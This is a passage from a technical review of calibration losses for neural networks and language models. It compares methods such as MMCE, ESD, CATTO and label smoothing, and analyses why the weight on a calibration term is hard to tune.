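Another approach is to estimate the calibration error of each training batch and add the estimate to the loss. The ECE is awkward to use this way because it jumps when an answer moves from one bin to the next. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) tried it in *ESD* on an image classifier for CIFAR-100. It reduced the test ECE from 0.224 to 0.146 with batches of 512 images, but only to 0.210 with batches of 128. They suggest that the ECE of a small batch is too biased. With few answers in each bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

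The **maximum mean calibration error (MMCE)** avoids bins by comparing every pair of answers. Let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let aᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared MMCE of a batch of N answers is

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − cᵢ)(aⱼ − cⱼ) exp(−|cᵢ − cⱼ| / φ)

The exponential is a kernel that gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. With enough data, the MMCE is zero only if the model is calibrated at every confidence level. Its extra setting, the kernel width φ, controls how far errors at different confidence levels can offset each other.

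The hundred answers from the opening example (60 at a confidence of 0.95 and 40 at 0.60) show the effect. Both groups were overconfident in the original and the second was underconfident in the variant, but the ECE was 0.11 both times. With φ = 0.2, the squared MMCE is 0.0091 in the original and 0.0079 in the variant. The gap is larger with φ = 0.8 (0.0108 and 0.0062), because the underconfident group cancels more of the other group's overconfidence when the kernel is wide.

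**Soft-binned ECE** keeps the bins but lets each answer belong partly to several of them. An answer's share in a bin is proportional to exp(−(c − centre)² / s), where c is its confidence and s controls how widely it is spread. With 15 bins and s = 0.0001, an answer with a confidence of 0.80 counts half in each of the two nearest bins. With s = 0.1, it is spread over much of the range, and the bins hardly separate confidence levels. Both the number of bins and s have to be chosen, and Yoon and colleagues found that the results of soft-binned ECE, like those of MMCE, varied considerably with such internal settings.

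### Expected squared difference

Yoon and colleagues propose the expected squared difference (ESD), a term that has no internal settings and uses running totals instead of bins. For a confidence level α, let d(α) be the average of a − c over all answers, counting answers with confidence above α as zero. A calibrated model has d(α) = 0 at every level. The ESD is the average of d(α)², with α running over the model's own confidences.

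In the opening example, d(0.60) is 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.60) = −0.02. At 0.95 the running total also includes the larger group, so d(0.95) is −0.02 + 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.95) = −0.11. The ESD is 0.4 × 0.02² + 0.6 × 0.11² = 0.0074. In the variant, d(0.60) is +0.02 and d(0.95) is −0.07, so the ESD falls to 0.0031. ESD is zero only for a calibrated model, but errors in opposite directions partly offset each other, as they do in a wide-kernel MMCE.

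Estimating ESD from a batch of N answers takes three steps:

1. For each answer i, go through the other N − 1 answers. Record gᵢⱼ = aⱼ − cⱼ if answer j has a confidence no higher than that of i, and 0 if it has a higher one.
2. Take the mean ḡᵢ of these values and their sample variance Sᵢ².
3. Average the corrected squares over the batch: ESD ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ [ḡᵢ² − Sᵢ² / (N − 1)].

The subtraction is needed because noise in an average makes its square too large in expectation. A calibrated model that is always 70% confident has a true ESD of zero, but in a batch of 64 the estimate without the subtraction would average 0.21 / 63 = 0.0033, more than the ESD of the variant above. The subtraction makes the estimate right on average, although it can be negative in a single batch.

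Yoon and colleagues argue that the gradient is therefore right on average too. That holds only if the ranking of the answers stays fixed, but a small change to the network can swap two answers or make a wrong answer right, and automatic differentiation doesn't account for such jumps. Still, the method worked with small batches in their tests. For a BERT model on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the ECE stayed between 0.010 and 0.011 for batches of 64 to 512.

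Fine-tuning of large language models often uses much smaller batches. Xiao and colleagues used a batch size of 2. The ESD of the answers is undefined at that size because the sample variance divides by N − 2. Accumulating gradients over several small batches doesn't solve this, because the estimate depends on comparisons between answers in the same batch.

The data used to compute the calibration term also matters. A network that has memorised its training set gets nearly every example right and is nearly certain of every answer, so it is already calibrated on that data and the term has nothing to correct. Yoon and colleagues therefore used interleaved training, an existing scheme that reserves 10% of the training data for the calibration term and uses the rest for cross-entropy.

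Training with ESD reduced the ECE of the BERT model from 0.042 to 0.010, while accuracy fell from 90.2% to 89.3%. Temperature scaling alone also gave 0.010, with no loss of accuracy. For a RoBERTa model on ANLI, a harder version of the task, ESD reduced the ECE from 0.359 to 0.288 and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.042. Combining the two methods gave the lowest ECE on both datasets, at 0.007 for BERT and 0.035 for RoBERTa. "Tuning-free" in the paper's title refers only to the internal settings. λ still has to be tuned, and Yoon and colleagues tried 14 values.

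None of the batch estimates could replace cross-entropy. Their gradients reach the network only through its confidence, so they don't push the model towards the right answer over a wrong one. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores perfectly on them. When Xiao and colleagues trained four models on their own calibration term alone, the ECE fell to between 0.0002 and 0.013, but accuracy also fell, to between 23% and 28%.

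### Binned accuracy targets

That term was designed for language models that answer multiple-choice questions, and it works with small batches because it estimates accuracy over the whole training set. Each pass through the data goes as follows:

1. The model answers every training question, and the algorithm sorts the questions into bins of equal width by the confidence in the top option.
2. It calculates the accuracy in each bin.
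3. It builds a target distribution for each question. The model's top option gets the bin's accuracy, and the other options share the rest in their existing order.
4. Training minimises the fine-tuning loss plus λ times the mean squared difference between the model's distribution and the target.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and is right on 70% of the questions in that confidence bin. The top option's target is then 0.70. A formula based on the hyperbolic tangent divides the remaining 0.30 among the other three, and in its simplest version their targets are 0.103, 0.102 and 0.095. The targets keep the model's ranking, but the three lower options become almost equal.

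For a fixed set of targets, the term is lowest when confidence equals the bin's accuracy, so it rewards calibration. Besides λ, the user must choose the number of bins, a measure of distance and a rule for the lower options. Xiao and colleagues prove convergence only for two-option questions, with cross-entropy in place of squared error and with probabilities adjusted directly instead of through a network.

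The construction has two weaknesses. First, the target puts 0.70 on the model's preferred option even when that option is wrong, while the fine-tuning loss lowers that option's probability. Second, the accuracies come from the training questions, so as the model memorises those questions, the top bin's accuracy approaches 100% and the target approaches certainty. Calculating the accuracies on held-out questions would avoid the second problem.

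Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each model for five passes over 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. Their main method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), applies cross-entropy only to the answer letter and omits the calibration term, which they found made little difference there. The regularised version (RCFT) also trains on the text of the question and includes the term with λ = 1. The table shows the ECE on test questions from the same datasets, with accuracy in brackets.

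| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 0.195 (62%) | 0.113 | 0.024 (64%) | 0.090 (83%) |
| Vicuna | 0.142 (43%) | 0.060 | 0.038 (45%) | 0.047 (60%) |
| OLMo 2 | 0.156 (62%) | 0.067 | 0.054 (66%) | 0.099 (85%) |
| Mistral | 0.201 (63%) | 0.080 | 0.065 (65%) | 0.098 (83%) |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, without a calibration term, gives the lowest ECE in every row. This agrees with the earlier finding that cross-entropy can improve calibration when the starting model is poorly calibrated and the training data match the test data. But the temperature-scaling baseline may be weak. Jin and colleagues, using the same Llama model and a similar mixture of questions, reached an ECE of 0.022 with a fitted temperature.

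Comparing RCFT with the same training at λ = 0 shows what the term contributes. For three of the four models, the term barely changed the ECE, which went from 0.088 to 0.090 for Llama, went from 0.100 to 0.099 for OLMo 2, and stayed at 0.098 for Mistral. Their accuracy fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. Llama's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%, and if the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell by about as much, from about 98% to 92%. Only Vicuna became noticeably better calibrated, with its ECE falling from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

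Xiao and colleagues explain such trade-offs by arguing that a model can't be perfectly calibrated above a certain accuracy. But the definition of calibration doesn't impose such a limit. Replacing each distribution that any model outputs with the actual frequencies of the right answers on the questions where it outputs that distribution produces a calibrated model that is at least as accurate as the original. A conflict between accuracy and calibration can therefore come only from what a particular network and training method can learn.

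### CATTO: a loss that is linear in confidence

The same term could be added during preference optimisation, where much of the overconfidence arises. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, instead add a simpler loss to DPO, calculated at every token. If c is the probability of the model's top token and z is the probability that this token is correct, the loss is

z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c

This is the expected value of |a − c|, the absolute difference between the outcome a (1 or 0) and the confidence c. The ECE of a batch reduces to it when every bin contains a single answer. Parikh and colleagues justify it by proving that its average is never lower than the ECE, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the ECE.

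The ceiling is a poor guide, because the lowest ceiling doesn't go with the lowest error. Rearranged, the loss is z + (1 − 2z)c, a straight line in c. With z = 0.7 it equals 0.7 − 0.4c:

| Confidence c | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When z is above 0.5, the loss is lowest at c = 1 rather than at the honest confidence, c = z. When z is below 0.5, it is lowest at the lowest possible confidence. This is the same line as the loss 1 − p, the earlier example of a loss that rewards overconfidence. One appendix to the paper states that the minimum is at c = z, but two others contradict this. One shows that absolute error on right-or-wrong outcomes drives predictions to 0 or 1, and the other derives the constant slope 1 − 2z.

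Since z is unknown during training, Parikh and colleagues replace it with σ(m), where m is the probability of the token in the training response minus that of its strongest competitor. Because m lies between −1 and 1, σ(m) lies between 0.27 and 0.73, reaching only 0.73 when the model is certain of a correct token. The slope is therefore never steep, but its direction is unchanged. On a preferred response, the loss raises the model's confidence wherever its top token matches the response and lowers it elsewhere.

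On the rejected response, the method replaces the substitute with 1 minus its value, so a match lowers confidence. This could be useful because the preferred responses in these experiments end in a correct answer and the rejected ones in a wrong answer, so a model that can recognise faulty reasoning would learn to be less confident after it. If the model can't recognise it, the upward and downward pushes on confidence tend to cancel. The pairs also contain no information about how often the model is right, because every pair has exactly one right and one wrong answer.

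Parikh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on five datasets. The model writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer, and its confidence is the probability of the answer label. Compared with ordinary DPO, CATTO reduced ECE by 0.022 to 0.076 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. The most informative comparison is with DPO + BCE, which replaces CATTO's linear loss with binary cross-entropy but keeps the same substitute for z.

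| Dataset | DPO | DPO + BCE | DPO + CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.194 | 0.158 | 0.151 |
| SNLI | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.191 |
| ANLI | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.225 |
| TLDR | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.260 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.259 | 0.239 | 0.233 |

On every dataset except ANLI, DPO + BCE achieved about three quarters or more of CATTO's improvement, even though the two losses reward different confidence levels. When the model is confident of a correct token, CATTO pushes its confidence towards 1, while binary cross-entropy is lowest when confidence equals the substitute, which is at most 0.73. The differences between the two methods' results are small compared with the spread across the five random seeds. The paper labels this spread "variance" in its tables and "standard deviation" in its text. No difference reaches two standard errors even if the figures are variances, which would make the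 results look more precise.

This suggests that much of the gain comes from something the two methods share. Both trained on only 500 preference pairs. CATTO also made two passes over the data, compared with six for ordinary DPO, and Parikh and colleagues report that CATTO works best with limited data and few passes. Since DPO can keep increasing the log-odds for as long as it runs, less training alone could leave the model less overconfident. Running ordinary DPO on the same 500 pairs for two passes would test this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

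The size of the gradients supports the same conclusion. CATTO averages its loss over all the tokens in a response and multiplies it by λ = 0.1. For a 500-token response, with the substitute for z held fixed, the gradient on a logit at the answer label is at most 0.1 × 0.46 × 0.25 / 500, or about 0.00002. The DPO gradient on a label with probability 0.5 starts at 0.025 if k is 0.1, which is roughly a thousand times as large. Small gradients can add up over many tokens, but CATTO's is unlikely to control the confidence of the answer directly.

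The learning rate may also have contributed, because Parikh and colleagues chose the one with the lowest validation ECE for each preference method and seed. They tuned DPO the same way, so the learning rate is a less convincing explanation for the difference between methods.

Parikh and colleagues also trained on MMLU and tested on the five other datasets, where CATTO's ECE was 0.015 to 0.104 lower than DPO's. These results are hard to interpret because some of the accuracies are below chance. On TLDR, where the task is to pick the better of two summaries, no method was right more than 30% of the time. The paper also doesn't show that CATTO beats temperature scaling. The researchers fitted a temperature only to the model before DPO, then sampled answers at that temperature, which changed the accuracy. The natural baseline would have been to fit a temperature after DPO.

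### Training on known distributions

All these terms are meant to compensate for training examples that show one outcome and not its probability. If the probabilities are known, they can serve as the target, and cross-entropy needs no second term. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for requests such as "generate one random number from a Poisson distribution with mean 4".

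An answer can take several tokens, so the distribution over answers is first converted into one for each next token. Suppose the valid answers are 1, 2, 10 and 12, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and each digit is a token. Three of the answers start with 1, so the first token should be "1" with probability 0.6 and "2" with probability 0.4. After "1", the model should stop with probability 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, write "0" with probability 0.50 and write "2" with probability 0.17. Training minimises the KL divergence from these targets to the model's predictions, so the optimum is the requested distribution, and there is no λ to set.

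Baldelli and colleagues compared this soft-target method with ordinary cross-entropy on answers drawn at random from the same distribution. In theory the two have the same optimum, because the average of many random draws is the soft target. A single draw carries much less information than a soft target, so the main runs used 1,988 training steps for random draws and 189 for soft targets. With the same number of steps, the two methods produced statistically indistinguishable results.

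This directly tests the claim that cross-entropy rewards probabilities that match the true frequencies. The model saw the same prompts repeatedly, but with new random answers each time. Memorising one answer didn't help it predict the next, so it learned how often each answer occurred.

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families. They measured error as the average distance between the sampled numbers and those the distribution should produce, relative to the width of the distribution. Both methods typically reduced this error to between a half and a quarter of its original value. The change also extended to requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city. For Qwen3 14B, soft targets raised the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability from about 4 to 536.

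Training lowered GSM8K scores substantially, and most of the smaller models also did worse on a combined set of general tests. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models less inclined to reason at length. The soft-target method also has its own settings, because continuous distributions have to be cut into a finite list of answers. Baldelli and colleagues used 1,001 values for soft targets and 16,384 for random draws.

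Calibration here means matching a requested distribution, which is different from being right 70% of the time at 70% confidence. Most factual questions have one right answer and no known distribution to use as a target. The method is easier to apply where several people have labelled each example. If seven of ten annotators call a comment offensive, the target can be 0.7, although the model then learns to predict how annotators will vote. For questions with a single answer, the target has to come from the model's own accuracy on similar questions, as in Xiao and colleagues' bins, so it depends on which questions count as similar.

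## Why the weight is hard to set

An auxiliary term needs a strength, either a weight λ or a setting such as the ε in label smoothing. A strength that works in one training run often fails in another, for several separate reasons. Finding out which one applies is useful because only some of these failures can be fixed by changing the weight.

### The right amount of softening depends on accuracy

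Label smoothing and the entropy penalty lower confidence regardless of how often the model is right. On memorised questions with four options, label smoothing gives a confidence of 1 − ε + ε/4, or 1 − 0.75ε. Suppose the model is equally confident on new questions and gets 70% of them right. Its confidence is within 0.05 of its accuracy only if ε is between 0.33 and 0.47. For a model that gets 90% right, ε must be between 0.07 and 0.20. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of ε suits both models. An ε of 0.27, halfway between the two ranges, makes the first model overconfident by 0.10 and the second underconfident by 0.10.

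The entropy penalty has the same problem. For a memorised question with two options, the loss is −ln q − λH(q), where q is the probability of the right answer and H(q) is the entropy. Setting its derivative to zero gives

λ = 1 / (q ln(q / (1 − q)))

A confidence of 0.70 needs a λ of about 1.69, and a confidence of 0.90 needs 0.51. To stay within 0.05 of those targets, λ must be between 1.21 and 2.49 for the first and between 0.36 and 0.68 for the second, so the ranges don't overlap. Confidence also changes very unevenly with λ, so a search over 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would produce confidences of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.78, and miss 0.90.

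The same conflict arises within one model that is right on 90% of history questions and 70% of physics questions. A single temperature can't suit both subjects either, but refitting a temperature takes seconds, while changing ε requires retraining the model.

Real models are usually less confident on new questions than on memorised ones, so these ranges aren't values to copy. Even a single method can need very different strengths in different experiments. Jin and colleagues added an entropy penalty to fine-tuning and chose its weight by grid search. When they trained on general instructions and tested on multiple-choice exams, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.143 for Llama but rose from 0.112 to 0.139 for OLMo 2. For Mistral it fell from 0.335 to 0.210, but accuracy dropped from 60% to 44%. When they instead trained on 2,000 exam questions for five passes, all four models became more accurate,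 but their ECE ended between 0.21 and 0.27, which was worse than before training for three of them. This was probably because the models memorised the questions and the penalty was too weak to offset it.

Jin and colleagues conclude that no fixed weight can match their method, CALM, which learns a scale and an offset for each token's logit to increase entropy on held-out questions while the model minimises cross-entropy. But entropy keeps rising after a model has become underconfident, so increasing it has no natural stopping point. Jin and colleagues also chose CALM's learning rate by searching for the lowest ECE, so the method replaces a weight that needs tuning with a learning rate that needs tuning.

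Comparing confidence and accuracy separately for each subject reveals this problem. If the model has nearly the same confidence in every subject while its accuracy varies, changing the strength of the calibration loss will only move the error from one subject to another.

### A large vocabulary absorbs the smoothing

The ranges for ε apply only if smoothing covers just the four answer letters. In language models, smoothing normally spreads ε over the whole vocabulary. As shown earlier, this leaves the confidence among the letters almost unchanged at the optimum. With ε = 0.1 and the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3, that confidence is 0.999997 for a memorised answer, and lowering it to 0.70 would require ε = 0.99995. Huang and colleagues explain the effect of vocabulary size differently, and this calculation is not theirs.

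In their experiments, smoothing with an ε of 0.1 did improve calibration. After fine-tuning on Tulu3 data, it lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral 7B. These models must have stopped well short of the optimum of the smoothed loss, since a model that reached it would write a random token about one time in ten.

The gradients may explain why stopping early helps. Suppose the right letter has a probability of 0.97 and the other letters share nearly all of the remaining 0.03. Smoothing lowers the right letter's logit, and the softmax redistributes the lost probability to the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of it goes to the other letters. The gradient raising the logit of each of the remaining 128,000 tokens is less than a millionth, so they gain probability very slowly. At first, smoothing over the vocabulary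 therefore acts much like smoothing over the letters. With enough training, the probability moves to the irrelevant tokens, and the model again becomes more confident in the right letter relative to the other letters. The effect of ε therefore depends on how long training lasts.

Huang and colleagues were trying to explain why smoothing helped their 8-billion-parameter model more than the smaller ones. A model computes its logits by multiplying a vector of D numbers, where D is its hidden size, by a matrix with one column per token. They show that the length of the resulting list of logits is at most ρ√D, where ρ combines the norm of the matrix with the largest entry the vector can have. This limits how far one logit can rise above the others. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the highest confidence the model can reach is approximately

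1 / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−ρ√D))

A small hidden size and a large vocabulary lower this limit, so Huang and colleagues suggest that smoothing has less to correct in small models.

Whether the limit matters in practice depends heavily on ρ. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and ρ = 0.25, the highest possible confidence is 0.39 for a hidden size of 2,048 and 0.99 for a hidden size of 4,096. If ρ is 0.5, even the smaller model can reach 0.99998. Applying the argument to particular models therefore requires measured values of ρ for those models.

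One of their results also counts against it. Gemma2-2B has a small hidden size and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident model they tested, and smoothing lowered its ECE from 0.341 to 0.020. They attribute this to softcapping, a function in Gemma 2 that limits the size of the logits. But by their own argument, softcapping should have the opposite effect, because limiting the logits should make high confidence harder to reach.

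It is easy to check where the smoothing moves probability by recording the top letter's probability before and after dividing by the sum over the letters. If the first value falls towards 1 − ε while the second stays near 1, the smoothing is moving probability to irrelevant tokens. Spreading ε over the answer letters alone would fix this.

### On memorised data, a calibration term has little to correct

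Terms that measure calibration error, such as ESD and soft-binned ECE, lower confidence only where it exceeds accuracy. In principle, they can adapt to a model that is right 70% or 90% of the time. But they can only correct errors present in the data used to compute them.

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, prove how small those errors become. Define the margin of an example as the right answer's logit minus the highest of the other logits. Once a model with K possible answers gets every training example right,

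Q / K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q

where Q is the average of e^(−margin). The reason is simple. If every answer is right, accuracy is 1 in every bin, so the ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. With four options and three equally weak rivals, a margin of 4 gives a training ECE of 0.052 and a margin of 8 gives 0.001. Cross-entropy keeps increasing the margins, so the training ECE approaches zero.

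Good calibration on the training data does not guarantee good calibration on new questions, where some answers are wrong and a larger lead for the model's preferred answer can make it more confidently wrong. Yoon and colleagues found that when a network was trained with cross-entropy alone, its expected calibration error (ECE) approached zero on the training data but rose on the test data. Morosini and colleagues found the most extreme case in small image classifiers trained with the Muon optimiser, which produced unusually large margins. Training ECE was near zero, while test ECE stayed high.

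Increasing λ doesn't help here, and may do harm. If every answer in a batch is right and the average confidence is 0.98, the model is underconfident by 0.02 on that batch. The calibration term then raises confidence, as cross-entropy does. The signs of this problem are a training ECE near zero, a much higher held-out ECE, and little change in either as λ increases. Label smoothing and the entropy penalty avoid it because they lower confidence even when every answer is right.

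The interleaved training described earlier remedies this by computing the calibration term on reserved examples that cross-entropy doesn't use. Yoon and colleagues credit this method to Karandikar and colleagues (2021). The model makes realistic mistakes on the reserved examples, so the term has a gap to correct. But reserving them leaves less data for cross-entropy. Yoon and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 into 40,500 for cross-entropy, 4,500 for the calibration term and 5,000 for validation. The validation images have to be separate because the reserved ones influence training and so can't give a fair test of λ.

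The split is less practical with a small fine-tuning set. Reserving 10% of 3,000 questions leaves only 300 for the calibration term. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, its accuracy on 300 questions could be 65% or 75% by chance, and training will match its confidence to that figure. The network may also learn to recognise the reserved questions and adjust its confidence only on those.

Wang and Golebiowski (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, use held-out data less directly. They train an image classifier with focal loss, and a second, small network chooses γ separately for each training image. They train only this small network to reduce calibration error on held-out images. Those images affect the classifier only through γ, so it has less opportunity to memorise them. This removes the need to choose γ by hand, but they still had to tune a scaling constant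 in the small network.

### The two losses push with different and changing force

Reserved data gives the term something to correct, but λ still has to make it strong enough to counter cross-entropy. How large λ has to be depends on the term's formula. Suppose a model has memorised its training questions and has the same confidence, c, on those and on the reserved questions, where its accuracy is A. If the term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, the total loss is

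−ln c + λ(c − A)²

The derivative of the total loss with respect to c is −1/c + 2λ(c − A). If λ is below 1 / (2(1 − A)), the derivative is negative for every c up to 1, so the loss is lowest at full confidence and the calibration term has no effect. That threshold is 1.67 at 70% accuracy and 5 at 90%. If the term is instead the absolute gap, λ|c − A|, it has no effect up to λ = 1, and from λ = 1/A the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. The table shows the confidence that minimises each total loss.

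| λ | Squared gap, 70% accuracy | Squared gap, 90% accuracy | Absolute gap, 70% accuracy | Absolute gap, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A weight λ of 2 closes the gap between confidence and accuracy completely if the loss penalizes the absolute gap, but barely changes it if the loss penalizes the squared gap. A λ taken from a paper is therefore meaningful only for the formula that paper used. The table also shows an advantage over softening, because a λ of 14 with the squared gap brings confidence within 0.05 of accuracy in both cases, and no single softening ε could do that.

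Such a large weight is a problem because the balance between the losses changes during training. Early in fine-tuning, the model might be right on 70% of both the training and the reserved questions, with a confidence of 0.80. The average cross-entropy gradient on the top answer's logit is then 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, which lowers confidence. The squared-gap term adds 2λ × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.032λ, in the same direction. Later, the model has memorised the training questions but is still right on only 70% of the reserved ones, and its confidence is 0.95 on both. The cross-entropy gradient is now −0.05, which raises confidence, while the squared-gap term's gradient of about 0.024λ lowers it.

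With λ = 1, the calibration term is unnecessary at the start of training and too weak at the end. With λ = 14, it is strong enough at the end, but its gradient is more than four times that of cross-entropy at the start, when the model should mostly be learning to answer. Logging the two gradients separately would reveal this.

Introducing the calibration term later in training brings its own difficulties. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, compared calibration methods on image classifiers. Methods that combined losses in two phases were more accurate than single-loss methods, but they trained less stably and were less well calibrated. Calibration also fluctuated between passes over the data, so the λ that looks best can depend on when training stops. They recommend plotting accuracy against calibration throughout training instead of only at the end.

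One proposed loss adjusts its weight automatically. It adds an "unknown" class and rewards the classifier for assigning probability to it. The weight on this reward is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of "unknown", so it falls to zero once "unknown" is at least as probable as every wrong class. Two other settings still need tuning for each dataset and architecture.

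Another approach is to apply the two losses to different outputs. *GrACE* (2025) trains a language model to end each response with a special token, and measures confidence by how closely the model's internal state matches that token's embedding, rather than by the probability of the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning would make the token more likely after every response, right or wrong, so *GrACE* leaves the token out of the fine-tuning loss. That removes the direct conflict, but both losses still change the same network, so a weight still has to balance them.

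The effect of a given weight also depends on the optimiser. Morosini and colleagues added two terms to cross-entropy that encourage predictions to stay stable under small changes to an image. They kept both weights fixed and trained the same network with four optimisers. With Muon, the added terms reduced test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019. With SAM, which already gave good calibration without them, test ECE fell only from 0.020 to 0.017, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

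### Small batches give noisy and biased estimates

A calibration term needs an estimate of accuracy, and a single batch gives a noisy one. If the true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of the accuracy in a batch is 0.32 with 2 answers, 0.06 with 64 and 0.02 with 512. A λ of 14 was meant to leave a gap of no more than 0.05, which is smaller than the standard error for a batch of 64. Increasing λ amplifies the noise as well as the signal. The noise averages out over many small steps, so the best λ also depends on the batch size and the learning rate.

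Binned estimates are also biased upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads its answers evenly over five bins, with confidences from 0.55 to 0.95, its true ECE is zero, but the estimate averages about 0.06 in batches of 125 answers and 0.03 in batches of 500. Xiao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the error of a binned estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers. At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many answers.

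In small bins, the gradient can even point the wrong way. The absolute gap lowers confidence if a bin's accuracy in the batch is below its confidence, and raises it if accuracy is above. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to every answer in a bin and is right 90% of the time. With fewer than 100 answers in the bin, accuracy exceeds 0.99 only if all n answers are right, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. The average push on confidence is therefore proportional to

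1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ

where a positive value lowers confidence. It is −0.80 with one answer, −0.18 with five and +0.76 with twenty. With fewer than seven answers in the bin, the term makes this overconfident model more confident on average. With one answer per bin, the term is the same linear loss that CATTO uses. A squared gap behaves better, because with one answer it becomes the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule.

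This may partly explain why adding the ECE to the loss helped much less with small batches than with large ones in Yoon and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment.

Wang and Golebiowski replace the bins with a kernel, which estimates the accuracy at each confidence level from nearby answers and gives closer ones more weight. This removes the dependence on where the bins begin and end. They call the result unbiased, but it still depends on the width of the kernel. A wide kernel mixes answers whose true accuracies differ. A very narrow one compares each answer only with itself, which produces the linear loss again. (The paper says that this limit is the Brier score, but the Brier score squares the difference and their formula doesn't.)

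A simple check for noise is to repeat a run with the same λ and a different random seed. If the two results differ as much as results for neighbouring values of λ do, the search is mostly selecting lucky runs. A larger batch, or an estimate pooled over many batches, will then help more than a finer search.

### Does higher accuracy rule out calibration?

Even with a noiseless estimate, λ would be hard to set if calibration and accuracy were incompatible. Xiao and colleagues argue that they become incompatible above a threshold accuracy. They set this threshold at the accuracy of a target model, which they define as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold, in what they call the calibratable regime, can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while one above it, in the non-calibratable regime, can't.

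The second claim follows from the definition. If the target is the most accurate calibrated model, any more accurate model must be miscalibrated. Whether this matters depends on where the threshold is, which Xiao and colleagues leave open, since the 60% in their diagram is only an illustration.

They also prove bounds for the two regimes, using a quantity called the target calibration error (TCE). This is the average difference between a model's probabilities and those of the target model, and it is never smaller than the class-wise ECE, a version of the ECE that checks every option's probability. They show that for any accuracy a, some model with that accuracy satisfies

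TCE ≤ 2 × |target accuracy − a|

The proof assumes that a model can represent any probability distribution. Such a model could give every right answer a probability of 1, which would make it perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues describe a model like this as an example of good calibration. If such a model is possible, the threshold is 100% and no model can be above it. The non-calibratable regime can exist only if models are limited in what they can represent, which contradicts the assumption behind the bounds.

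Practitioners also cannot use the bounds to determine which regime a particular model is in or how large λ should be. The upper bound holds for some model at each accuracy, not for every model with that accuracy. A model at the threshold with 60% accuracy and 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35, although the formula gives zero. The lower bound applies to the TCE, not the ECE, and includes an unknown constant that could be close to zero.

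A more plausible source of conflict is the direction in which each loss moves the model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studies this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for an overconfident model that tends to be more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Making the right responses more likely raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. The paper's proposition states that the two gradients point in opposing directions here.

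That holds if the calibration term treats accuracy as a fixed target, as a term computed from batch estimates normally does. Such a term leaves out the fact that a more accurate model needs less correction. Suppose right responses have an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. If training moves 10 percentage points of probability from wrong responses to right ones without changing the confidence of each response, accuracy rises by 0.10 and average confidence by only 0.01, so the gap between them narrows by 0.09. The conflict between the gradients therefore doesn't imply an upper limit on the accuracy of a calibrated model.

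If accuracy falls as λ rises, fitting a temperature to the model trained with λ = 0 helps to identify the cause. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, so if it lowers the held-out ECE to the level that the larger λ achieved, good calibration didn't require the drop in accuracy, and the added term or its weight was responsible.

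## What tuning experiments report

A sweep trains the same model several times, each time with a different weight on the calibration loss, and compares the results. It can show how wide the range of good weights is only if it includes some that are too weak and some that are too strong, and if results differ more between weights than between repeated runs with the same weight. Most of the sweeps below fail to meet at least one of these conditions. The sweeps come from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and image classification. The same weights would probably be too strong in base training, where a model memorises less.

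### A smoothing weight that sets the confidence

Wang and colleagues swept two calibration terms while testing their method, CogCalib. The method applies a calibration term only to examples the model already knows, because those had caused most of the overconfidence in their other experiments. An example counts as known if its loss is below a threshold. CogCalib regularly tests the model on a sample of training questions and resets the threshold to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

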